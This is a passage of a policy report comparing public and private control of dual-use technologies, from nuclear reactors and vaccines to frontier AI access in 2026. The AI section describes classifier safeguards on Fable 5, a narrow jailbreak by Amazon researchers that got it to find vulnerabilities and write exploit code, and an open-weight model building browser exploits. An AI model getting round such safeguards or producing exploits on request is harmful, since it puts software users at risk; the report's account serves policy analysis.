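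*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses citations in later patents to measure how much other inventors built on AT&T's work. It compares 4,533 AT&T patents with 70,180 from other owners, matched by publication year, technology class and number of earlier citations. Citations to the two groups followed the same path until 1954, when AT&T first proposed compulsory licensing. Over five years, other companies' citations to AT&T's patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations. The increase was 32% among start-ups and individual inventors but only about 6% among large, old companies.

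Newcomers also gained most in Nagaraj's study of Landsat and gold exploration, probably for the same reason: established companies can usually buy or negotiate access.

The settlement did not increase innovation in telecommunications equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. In the published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) again found a lasting increase only in other markets. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from AT&T's own manufacturer and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made, so the free patents were of little use to competitors, who could not reach customers.

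Citations miss unpatented inventions, and patent examiners add some citations themselves. The ban on AT&T entering other industries may also have encouraged newcomers there, so free licences may not explain the whole gain. AT&T did somewhat less follow-on work on its own patents after 1956, though not enough to cancel the gain. Regulators allowed AT&T a steady return on its investments, so a company without that protection might cut its research more if it expected to lose its patents.

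AT&T had also taught other companies how to use the transistor, one of its most important inventions. In 1952 it began licensing its transistor patents and held symposia for their engineers. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2023) found that use of the transistor then spread much faster, that the licences and the symposia both contributed, and that a later cut in royalties made no further difference. This supports the view that vaccine manufacturers in 2021 needed know-how as well as permission.

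### Does military research displace private research?

GPS and the internet began as military projects, and nuclear power grew out of the wartime bomb programme. Critics of military research argue that secrecy limits its civilian benefits and that it takes scientists and engineers away from private companies. If they are right, the research that produced these technologies may have kept the public from getting others.

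*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) tested the second claim with 23 years of data on 26 industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. It also studied French companies from 1980 to 2015. Governments may fund industries that are already growing, so a simple comparison could mislead. The study therefore used changes in national defence budgets, which depend mainly on wars and politics. A larger budget brings much more money to aerospace than to textiles, so the test was whether private research spending also rose more in aerospace.

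Moretti and colleagues (2025) found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research. Government money can pay for laboratories that a company also uses for civilian work. Economics Observatory's *Can defence spending boost growth and productivity in the UK?* adds that companies invest more when they expect the government to buy the result.

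US military research spending rose by a third after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and Moretti and colleagues estimate that the increase added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. Their study does not compare military research with other public research.

Civilian research may be a better investment than defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimate that non-defence research by the US government has returned 140% to 210% since the Second World War. According to ITIF (2024), an American think tank, they found no clear effect of defence research on productivity and suggest that its results often reach the public slowly. GCHQ's handling of public-key encryption is an extreme example of such a delay.

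### The entrepreneurial state

The economist Mariana Mazzucato makes a broader case for public investment in *The Entrepreneurial State* (2013). Economists often describe the government's role as correcting market failures, such as when nobody will pay for a private radio station. Mazzucato argues that governments also create markets by funding risky technologies long before investors will. Her best-known example is the iPhone, which relies on GPS, the internet, touchscreens and other technologies that public money helped develop.

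Some of the people Haddad interviewed made similar arguments. Jenn Gustetic, who used to work at NASA, said investors are more willing to accept the risk that a product won't sell than the risk that it won't work. The historian Matthew Hersch said the digital electronic computer would not exist without American government support. The US Army paid for ENIAC, an early computer, and the government was later the main buyer of the first transistors and integrated circuits.

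Mazzucato also argues that the public takes the risks while private investors keep most of the rewards. The US government supported loans to two young companies, the solar manufacturer Solyndra and the carmaker Tesla. Solyndra went bankrupt in 2011 and taxpayers lost most of the money. Tesla repaid its loan, but the government had no share in its later success. Mazzucato wants governments to ask for shares, royalties or limits on prices in return for their support.

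Deirdre McCloskey and Alberto Mingardi reply in *The Myth of the Entrepreneurial State* (2020) that paying for a product's components is different from inventing the product. Officials did not plan the iPhone, and Apple had to work out what people would buy. They also argue that Mazzucato selects successes and ignores what taxpayers would have done with the money. Public funding has had failures too. Klee Dienes told Haddad that the radio software the US Army gave his helicopter unit in Iraq opened to a blank screen with a menu of 17 actions, apparently because the lowest bidder had implemented a list of 17 requirements.

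The critics are right about intentions. The Pentagon did not want GPS in order to help phone networks, which ended up gaining the most from it. Hersch's claim about the computer is also hard to prove, since other people might have built one later. GCHQ and American academics invented public-key encryption independently within a few years of each other. But that invention took only a few clever people, not a large budget like ENIAC's. Moretti and colleagues' results are evidence against the idea that public research mostly replaces private research.

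The terms of public support matter more for access than who deserves the credit. Mazzucato's proposals could have added the price limits that American vaccine grants lacked, but a government that owned shares in a vaccine company would also have gained from high prices.

### Limits of the sample

All six technologies became famous because they worked, so the cases exclude government projects that produced nothing and companies that failed early. They therefore cannot show how often public or private investment leads to something worth sharing. The effect of access terms is still visible, because the best evidence compares the same Landsat archive or the same genes before and after the terms changed.

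The six technologies also don't include secret government work. Britain built its Colossus code-breaking computers in secret during the Second World War and destroyed most of them afterwards, so they did much less for civilian computing than they might have. More such cases would strengthen the conclusion that states restrict technologies they consider dangerous. Companies also leave inventions unused. According to Watzinger and colleagues, a 1934 investigation found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents but used only 4,225 of the inventions.

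Most of the cases are American. Congress pressed the Pentagon to stop degrading GPS, and researchers could challenge the encryption rules in court. A government that faced less pressure might have kept its restrictions, so the American record is a poor guide to whether states eventually relax them. The findings about cost and physical control should apply more widely, because in any country a reactor needs financing and a suitable grid, and software is easy to copy.

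Finally, nobody can observe the same technology under a different owner. Even EOSAT relied on government satellites, and Celera and the public genome project influenced each other. The record cannot show whether a private GPS would have become cheap, or whether a state-run internet would have reached as many people. There is better evidence about what happens once a technology exists. More people use it when the terms are open, and people with less money often gain most, as long as they can also get the equipment and skills they need.

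## Were state-run programmes safer than private ones?

A dual-use technology can cause harm through accidents, misuse by outsiders such as thieves and terrorists, or misuse by whoever controls it. State control can reduce one of these risks while increasing another. For example, soldiers can guard a government laboratory better than most companies could guard theirs, but they can also stop anyone from finding out what the government is doing inside.

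### Three reactor accidents

Private utilities ran the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and the Soviet state ran Chernobyl. In all three cases, someone had noticed a critical weakness well before the accident.

On 28 March 1979, a valve at Three Mile Island stuck open and let cooling water escape. The emergency cooling system started as designed, but the control panel did not show clearly what was happening, and the operators cut the emergency flow to a trickle. About half the core melted, according to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010). A presidential commission led by John Kemeny found that the same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at an Ohio plant, where the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had urged the company to send its customers clearer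 instructions, but it had not.

Chernobyl's reactor had two dangerous features. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so in the conditions on the night of the accident, 26 April 1986, boiling sped up the chain reaction, which caused more boiling. The control rods for stopping the reaction had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod was fully out, 1.25 metres of water lay beneath the graphite. As the rod came back in, the graphite pushed this water aside and briefly sped up the reaction at the bottom of the core. During a test that night, the operators had withdrawn almost all the rods when the emergency shutdown began. The IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992) concludes that the returning rods were probably a decisive factor, though nobody knows for certain what started the power surge.

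Soviet engineers had known about the rods' effect since 1983, when they started up a similar reactor at Ignalina in Lithuania. According to Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident*, tests that December also showed the effect at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The chief designer told other plants about the problem and promised changes but never made them.

Soviet officials left the rods out of the account they gave the IAEA in August 1986 and blamed the operators almost entirely. The agency's safety advisers found this plausible. In a 1992 report they corrected the account, noting for example that no rule had forbidden running the reactor at low power. They still criticised the operators for failing to reach the planned power level and changing the test on the spot. Some Soviet officials had also doubted the official account. A former staff member of the Soviet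 regulator recalls in Nuclear Engineering International that one of its inspectors investigated and blamed the reactor's designers.

A tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant on 11 March 2011 and cut off the power for cooling its reactors, three of which melted down. TEPCO, the plant's owner, had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but it ordered more studies instead of building defences. A commission of Japan's parliament blamed collusion among the company, the government and the regulator, which belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

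| | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima Daiichi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Private utility | Soviet state | Private utility |
| Earlier warning | Valve failure at another plant, 1977 | Rod tests, 1983 | Company's tsunami estimate, 2008 |
| Regulator | Separate agency since 1975 | Not independent | Part of the ministry promoting nuclear power |
| Radioactive iodine-131 released | Under 20 curies | About 48 million curies | About 3 million to 14 million curies |
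| Time until an official inquiry explained the main causes | 7 months | About 5 years | 16 months |

The huge difference in releases mostly reflects design. Three Mile Island's containment building held, while Chernobyl had no full containment building.

Three accidents are too few to establish an accident rate for either kind of owner. If state and private reactors had run for the same number of years at the same risk, one group would still have had at least two of the three accidents, and there would have been a one-in-four chance of all three falling in the same group. Owners within each group also differed. The Onagawa plant, which another private Japanese utility had built on higher ground, survived the same tsunami even though it was closer to the earthquake.

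Soviet planners had production targets that competed with safety, even though a state doesn't have to cut costs for profit. A 1966 decree called for 11.9 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 1977, two-thirds of it from the type of reactor later built at Chernobyl. When planners compared three designs for Chernobyl, this type came last on engineering and economic grounds, but they chose it because the equipment was easier to get. The IAEA found that the Soviet regulator was too weak to resist the pressure for production.

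### The Atomic Energy Commission

The United States had a similar conflict. From 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) made nuclear weapons, promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. Its officials feared that strict rules would drive away private investors.

In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build an experimental reactor within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's outside safety advisers said there was too little information to be sure it could run there without endangering the public. While the application was still under review, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, told Congress that he planned to attend the ground-breaking ceremony. The commission then approved construction by three to one, on condition that the utilities settle the safety questions before the reactor ran. It also refused to show the advisers' report to Michigan's governor. In 1966 a loose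 metal plate blocked the reactor's coolant and some of the fuel melted, though very little radioactivity escaped.

The AEC also mishandled doubts about emergency cooling. In 1970 and 1971, researchers in Idaho simulated a loss of coolant using an electrically heated core 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water ran out through the break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in several ways, so the tests did not prove that real systems would fail. But the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from its oversight committee in Congress. It had already moved money from this kind of safety research to the development of new reactors.

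The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attacked the temporary safety rules that the AEC issued in response. Public hearings on the rules lasted 135 days and showed that the agency's own experts disagreed about them. Walker and Wellock point out that the regulatory staff also imposed demanding standards over the industry's objections, but the AEC's secrecy made it hard for the public to trust them.

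According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed by 1974 that one agency should promote it and another should regulate it. Their reasons differed. President Nixon, for example, wanted faster licensing. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the law that split the Atomic Energy Commission to 11 October 1974. The NRC took over regulation the following January.

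Private owners normally have another reason to be careful, because accident victims can sue them. The government weakened this incentive to get reactors built. Private insurers offered $60 million of cover per reactor, and General Electric threatened to stop work on a plant near Chicago unless Congress provided more. In 1957 Congress added $500 million of public cover.

### The Cutter incident

On 12 April 1955, within hours of the news that Salk's polio vaccine worked, the US government licensed five companies to sell it. The vaccine was supposed to contain only killed virus, but some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus. Cutter recalled its vaccine on 27 April at the government's request. By then, children had received 380,000 doses, according to Gavi's book review *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*.

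Nathanson and Langmuir (1963), in *The Cutter Incident*, attributed more than 250 cases of polio to the company's vaccine. A review of Offit's later book of the same title gives a total of 40,000 cases, most of them mild, with 200 children paralysed and 10 killed.

Federal regulators had missed several warnings. For the 1954 trial, manufacturers had to make 11 batches in a row without live virus, but the government dropped this rule for commercial production. Cutter found live virus in about a third of its batches and discarded them, but it did not have to report this to anyone. Bernice Eddy, a government scientist, had also found that Cutter's vaccine samples paralysed monkeys, but the government licensed the vaccine anyway.

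The government then expanded its small vaccine office, required more sensitive tests and made companies report on every batch, including failed ones. A jury later found that Cutter had not been negligent but still had to compensate victims.

Private ownership does not explain the disaster well, because Eli Lilly and Parke-Davis, also private companies, made the same vaccine without a comparable failure. Public laboratories have also made fatal mistakes. In 1930 a public hospital in Lübeck, Germany, gave about 250 babies a tuberculosis vaccine that its own laboratory had contaminated with dangerous bacteria, and more than 70 of them died.

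### Theft and leaks

The best safety argument for state control is that a government can pay for armed guards, background checks and careful records to keep nuclear bomb material from outsiders, without recovering the cost from customers. In 1965, American inspectors could not account for about 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a private fuel plant in Apollo, Pennsylvania. To prevent losses, the AEC had relied largely on making companies pay for any uranium they lost. Some officials suspected that the uranium had gone to Israel, while others thought it was in the plant's pipes and waste, and nobody has settled the question. The AEC and later the NRC tightened security in the 1970s as terrorist attacks increased.

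How securely a state holds dangerous material depends on the condition of the state. The Soviet Union had relied on closed cities and fear of the police, more than on accurate inventories, to protect its nuclear material. In 1992, after the Soviet collapse, an employee of a state institute near Moscow stole about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time. The institute did not notice, and the police caught him by chance. However, no terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a nuclear bomb.

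States have more trouble guarding information than physical materials, because a thief can copy information and leave the original in place. In April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a secret NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The next month, attackers whom the American and British governments linked to North Korea used the tool to infect more than 200,000 computers, including many in English hospitals.

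### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, but the treaty had no inspectors to look for it.

In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB, the Soviet security service, took the hospital records. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson et al., 1994) mapped where the victims had been and found that most were in a narrow strip downwind of the facility. Matthew Meselson, an American biologist, had earlier considered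 the meat story plausible, much as the IAEA's advisers had first accepted the Soviet account of Chernobyl.

Democratic governments have also kept dangerous secrets. In December 1949, staff at the US government's Hanford plutonium plant in Washington State deliberately released roughly 8,000 curies of iodine-131, at least 400 times as much as escaped in the Three Mile Island accident. They wanted to learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production from the air. People living nearby did not learn of the release until 1986.

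Companies misuse technologies and hide evidence too. TEPCO, for example, falsified reactor inspection records for years. But a company cannot normally classify the evidence as a state secret or have the security service seize it.

### Ownership or independent oversight?

Independent oversight explains these outcomes better than ownership does. Chernobyl was state-owned and Fukushima was privately owned, but both had regulators that were too close to the people they regulated. The Soviet weapons programme had no outside oversight.

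Evidence from less dramatic failures supports the same conclusion. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities subject to the same American air-pollution and drinking-water laws. The public ones broke the rules more often and were less likely to face penalties. Regulators may find it harder to punish another part of government than a company. These violations were mostly routine, however, and may not predict disasters.

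Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, tested whether a stronger profit motive makes reactors less safe. About half of American reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold electricity at market prices and so had a stronger incentive to cut costs. Safety did not get worse, and by some measures it improved. The same regulator oversaw all these reactors before and after the change.

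Two cases are evidence against the importance of making safety regulators formally independent. The Three Mile Island accident happened four years after Congress created the NRC, and Kemeny's commission thought the NRC had kept some of the AEC's promotional attitude. The US Navy has run reactors for more than 7,000 reactor-years without a reactor accident, even though the same office develops the reactors and oversees their safety. That office did not have to attract private investors, and it became known for strict training and holding individuals responsible. The Soviet navy was also state-run but had several serious reactor accidents.

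The ignored warnings are weaker evidence than they seem, because investigators search for warnings after a disaster and nobody searches as hard at plants where nothing went wrong. Many of these plants may have ignored similar warnings and been lucky. Still, a regulator can act only on warnings it receives, so it needs access to test results and failed batches, enough staff to understand them, and the power to stop work.

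A government can also take away a regulator's independence. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its commissioners, the first such dismissal in the NRC's history, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC*. In *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues support targeted reforms and find some gains in efficiency, but warn against undermining the commission's independence.

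## Who can use frontier AI today, and how does it differ from the six technologies?

In most countries, anyone with an internet connection can use a capable AI model for free. The best models are harder to get. Companies sell some of them only by subscription, offer others only to customers they have vetted, and let their own staff use the newest first. The US government has also begun to influence who gets them, although it neither built them nor paid for most of their development.

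### Users, prices and countries

AI companies publish few comparable figures about their users. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, most of them on the free version. Three days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. That figure probably includes everyone who had access through a subscription or software, whether or not they had tried it. The 2 billion people who are offline cannot use any of these services.

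Free versions limit how much people can use and often which model they get. A standard subscription costs about $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is more than a fifth of average income in any country the World Bank classes as low-income. OpenAI sells a cheaper plan in India and many other countries. Subscribers can also face limits on the best model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), people on most paid plans could use up to half their weekly allowance on Fable 5 for the first week of July, and would then have to buy credits to use it.

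The price of a given level of ability falls quickly as cheaper models catch up. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared scores and list prices in late summer and found an open-weight model that scored two points below Fable 5 on a widely used index and cost 30% as much.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not serve China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. China also requires companies to pass a government review before releasing a chatbot to the public, so most people there use Chinese models. The hardware is even more concentrated. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving less than a fifth for everyone else. Someone in Kenya can still send questions to an American data centre, but only while the company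 and the US government allow it.

Some people poorly served by the large companies have built their own models. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that makes speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa can photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs offline on their phones. These models are far from the frontier, but identifying a plant disease doesn't require a frontier model.

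### Restricted and unreleased models

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. On Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for signs of a cyberattack. If they find any, they block the request and pass it to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless. Mythos 5 has fewer of these safeguards. Verdict, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected cybersecurity defenders, infrastructure providers and biology researchers.

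In June, OpenAI also limited a model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners and delayed its full public launch at the US government's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*. Sam Altman said that extensive safety testing was reasonable but that he disliked the government choosing OpenAI's customers.

Companies also use new models internally before releasing them, and sometimes hold them back over safety concerns. A company's own researchers may therefore have better AI for months than anyone outside can buy. Outsiders can't measure how much better the unreleased models are.

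### How far behind are open-weight models?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures in days how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first day on which a closed model on public sale had scored at least as high on a combined index of AI tests. On 3 December, the best open-weight model was China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and its successor, Fable 5.2, had since reached 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

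These figures depend on when the lag is measured. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. The lag at release shows no clear trend across earlier models. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, and 95 days for Kimi K3 this year. Epoch AI, using its own index, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

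The lag is longer in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October analysis by Barry for Epoch AI, found that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models of six to seven months before. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, released in June. It matched a closed model from February on short tasks and one from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks, a lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so their results don't show that the gap widened again between summer and October.

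A model that is months behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and worked out which flaws they repaired.

### Why an open-weight model is hard to withdraw

Anthropic's customers send their requests to computers that the company or its cloud partners control, so Anthropic can withdraw a model by refusing those requests. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the download page, but existing copies keep working without any connection to the developer, and anyone who has a copy can share it. PGP's supporters relied on this property of software in the 1990s.

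The safeguards are just as hard to enforce. Someone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the classifiers and retrain the model on examples in which it answers dangerous questions. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that this leaves defenders less time to prepare for new kinds of attack.

Governments could try to stop new open-weight releases. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban on open weights this summer and decided against it. The White House has a voluntary framework for checking the cyber risks of certain closed models, but it reportedly did not cover open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. An American ban would have limited effect on Chinese developers, who make most of the leading open-weight models.

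Not everyone who uses an open-weight model has secure access to it. Few people can afford the hardware for the largest models, so many rent time on a hosting company's copy, and a government could order that company to stop. If developers stopped publishing new weights, people could keep using the models they had downloaded, but those would soon be well behind the models on sale.

### The June 2026 export controls

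Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Before the launch, its staff, the US government, AISI and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total trying to get around Fable 5's safeguards. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

Researchers at Amazon did find a narrower method. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and on 12 June Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those working at Anthropic. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of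 export controls against a particular frontier model.

Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. It left its other models running. Businesses had to find out which of their programs sent requests to Fable 5 automatically. Greenberg Traurig warned that a company could break the rules without anyone logging in to the model, for example if a foreign employee used an internal tool that relied on it.

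Outsiders still know little about the government's reasons. Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways to bypass the safeguards. The Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post mentions a broader worry that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models.

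Neither reason fits the order very well. An American criminal could have used the same bypass, and a foreign intelligence service could have used an American's account. The Commerce Department may have chosen export controls simply because they let it act immediately.

Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the process. It said that Amazon's method had unlocked only routine defensive work, which less capable models could also do. In later tests, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest, could reproduce the demonstration of how to exploit one of them. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in law and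 "grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic had a commercial interest in this conclusion and ran the tests itself. But the claim is specific enough for the government to test. If the claim is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese model.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and access began to return the next day. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to its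 most capable new models, along with staff and computing power.

The suspension lasted 19 days, but those commitments have no end date. The government gained an early look at future models without a new law, much as it has influenced satellite companies through contracts and requests.

### How AI compares with the six technologies

On the scale applied earlier to the six technologies, access to AI in December 2026 looks roughly like this:

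| Type of model | Who can use it | Price | Quality | Wait | Security | Who sets the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, on general sale | Good | Mixed | Good | Good | Poor | Companies, under growing US government influence |
| Closed, for selected partners | Poor | Unknown | Good | Mixed | Poor | Companies and the US government |
| Open-weight, through a hosting company | Good | Good | Mixed | Good | Mixed | Developers and hosting companies |
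| Open-weight, on the user's own hardware | Poor | Poor | Mixed | Good | Good | Developers, when they choose a licence |

Frontier AI rates much better on waiting time than the older technologies. Scientists waited 36 years for free Landsat images, while people who want a free copy of today's best model may wait only a few months. Security is the main weakness for most users, because the cheap and convenient ways to use AI all depend on somebody else's computers.

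Marginal cost is an important difference between AI and GPS. An extra GPS receiver costs the operator nothing, but every AI answer uses electricity and time on scarce chips. Suppose an answer costs a company a tenth of a cent and a free user asks 20 questions a day. That user costs 60 cents a month, and 100 million such users cost $60 million a month. A company can cover this with advertising or subscriptions, but the cost gives it a reason to limit free use that the Pentagon never had. More chips will help, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months, although demand is also growing.

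The weights, like encryption software, cost almost nothing to copy, but running the model costs money every time somebody uses it. People still have to pay for that computing when the weights are published, just as they still had to pay for cables when the TCP/IP protocols were free.

Private investors fund most frontier AI development, whereas governments funded GPS, the early internet and much of the work on COVID-19 vaccines. Governments therefore have fewer chances to attach access conditions to AI than they had with vaccines. They can still use export controls, their own purchases and the threat of new laws, but these are better suited to restricting access than to widening it. AI companies also have to recover their spending, so they cannot give everything away as the US government did with the GPS signal.

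Frontier AI companies face more competition than the providers of most of the six technologies did. Several American companies sell models of similar quality, and Chinese developers give away the weights of models a few months behind, so customers can leave if one company raises its prices. Competition protects customers less from government restrictions. Anthropic and OpenAI both restricted models in June because of the same administration, and customers of Planet and Vantor had the same problem with satellite images.

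AI also changes much faster than the six technologies did. A GPS receiver from 1995 still works, and the main restriction on civilian GPS lasted a decade. A rule about a particular AI model may be out of date within six months, because the model is no longer the best or because anyone can download one that is just as capable.

Of the six technologies, commercial satellite imaging is probably the most similar to closed AI models, while open-weight models are more like encryption. In both satellite imaging and closed AI, private companies sell the best product, vet some of their customers and depend on the goodwill of one government. Foreign competitors and free, lower-quality alternatives limit what that government can achieve.

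### Is AI like Selective Availability?

Porteous and Kaplan compare today's AI safeguards with the Pentagon's degradation of the civilian GPS signal. They argue that the restriction was useful while GPS was new, because it gave the government time to develop regional jamming and a better military signal. They think the restriction's decline was predictable, because it degraded the civilian signal in a regular way instead of withholding it. Fable 5's safeguards likewise give a worse answer to some questions without removing the underlying ability from the model. For the long run, Porteous and Kaplan prefer targeted denial, in which companies check their customers' identities, refuse known bad actors and monitor use.

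In the June suspension, Anthropic switched off its models for everyone because it could not distinguish foreigners from Americans, much as the Pentagon had degraded the GPS signal worldwide to hinder a few enemies.

The GPS comparison fits the safeguards less well. Selective Availability made every civilian position less accurate, while Fable 5's classifiers affect only some subjects. They mostly affect programmers and security researchers, and someone who asks for help with a tax form still gets the full model. The Pentagon also could not see who was correcting the GPS signal, whereas Anthropic can see what its users ask, and it blocked Amazon's workaround within three weeks. Safeguards on closed models may therefore last longer than the history of GPS suggests. Open-weight models are more like GLONASS, Russia's undegraded alternative to GPS.

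Targeted denial is also harder for AI than for GPS. An army can jam satellite navigation over a battlefield, but a hacker can work from anywhere under a false name. Stricter identity checks would stop some hackers, but they would also exclude people without documents and some who have good reason to hide from their own government. The checks would not affect anyone running a downloaded model.

Porteous and Kaplan acknowledge that no single programme office controls AI, that more than a dozen developers are close to the frontier, and that models improve almost monthly. They also say the June controls left other companies unaffected. That is true of the formal order, but OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 at the government's request during the same weeks.

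Their claim that Selective Availability gained useful time is also doubtful, since the Pentagon suspended it during the Gulf War. The GPS case shows how a restriction can become pointless, but is weak evidence that temporary restrictions make people safer.

### Which comparison applies when?

Vermeer suggests choosing a historical model according to the properties of the AI in question. He was writing in 2024, before any of the current models existed. The first three columns below give his ratings of older technologies, and the last two apply the same criteria to AI in 2026:

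| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | New closed frontier model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, if capable enough |
| Dual-use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| High barriers to competing | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | Yes | Much lower, since others can build on it |
| Physical assets to control | Yes | Yes | No | Chips and data centres | Only the hardware that runs it |

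Vermeer thinks parts of the nuclear system, including an international agency like the IAEA, could work if AI is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and use, and dependent on physical assets that governments can monitor. If it poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the internet. For AI that is dangerous but easy to develop, he warns against copying the encryption controls. He prefers the example of genetic engineering, where scientists paused risky experiments in the 1970s and agreed on safety rules with the help of public bodies.

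These categories were meant for different kinds of AI, but one ability can now move between them in a few months. When a closed model can first find and exploit software flaws, only a few companies with enormous data centres can offer that ability, and a government can pressure any that are in its own country. Once an open-weight model can do the same, the government faces a situation much closer to PGP. Vermeer warned against policies that depend on stopping the spread of software or model weights, and thought that an attempt to monopolise frontier AI might prove as unrealistic as the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s.

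His view of the risks has held up less well. In 2024 he wrote that catastrophic scenarios for AI lacked the detail and rigour of those for nuclear war. The danger shown in the Firefox test is not catastrophic, but it is concrete, and officials can put a price on it. Restricting a closed model can give defenders perhaps four to seven months to fix vulnerable software before a comparable open-weight model appears.

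## Would public ownership of frontier AI spread its benefits more widely?

A government could take shares in AI companies, run a model of its own, take the companies over completely, or attach conditions to the money and contracts it gives them. Americans argued about all four ideas in 2026, often without separating them. Each would put different people in charge of prices and profits:

| Proposal | Owner of the models | Who sets prices | Who gets the profits | People abroad |
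|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government stake | Companies, with the government as a shareholder | Managers, under a board that includes government appointees | Private shareholders and the government | Can buy the service as now, but get none of the government's profits |
| Public AI service | A public body | The public body | Usually nobody, since taxpayers cover the costs | Depends on the licence |
| Full nationalisation | The government | The government | The government | Only as foreign and security policy allow |
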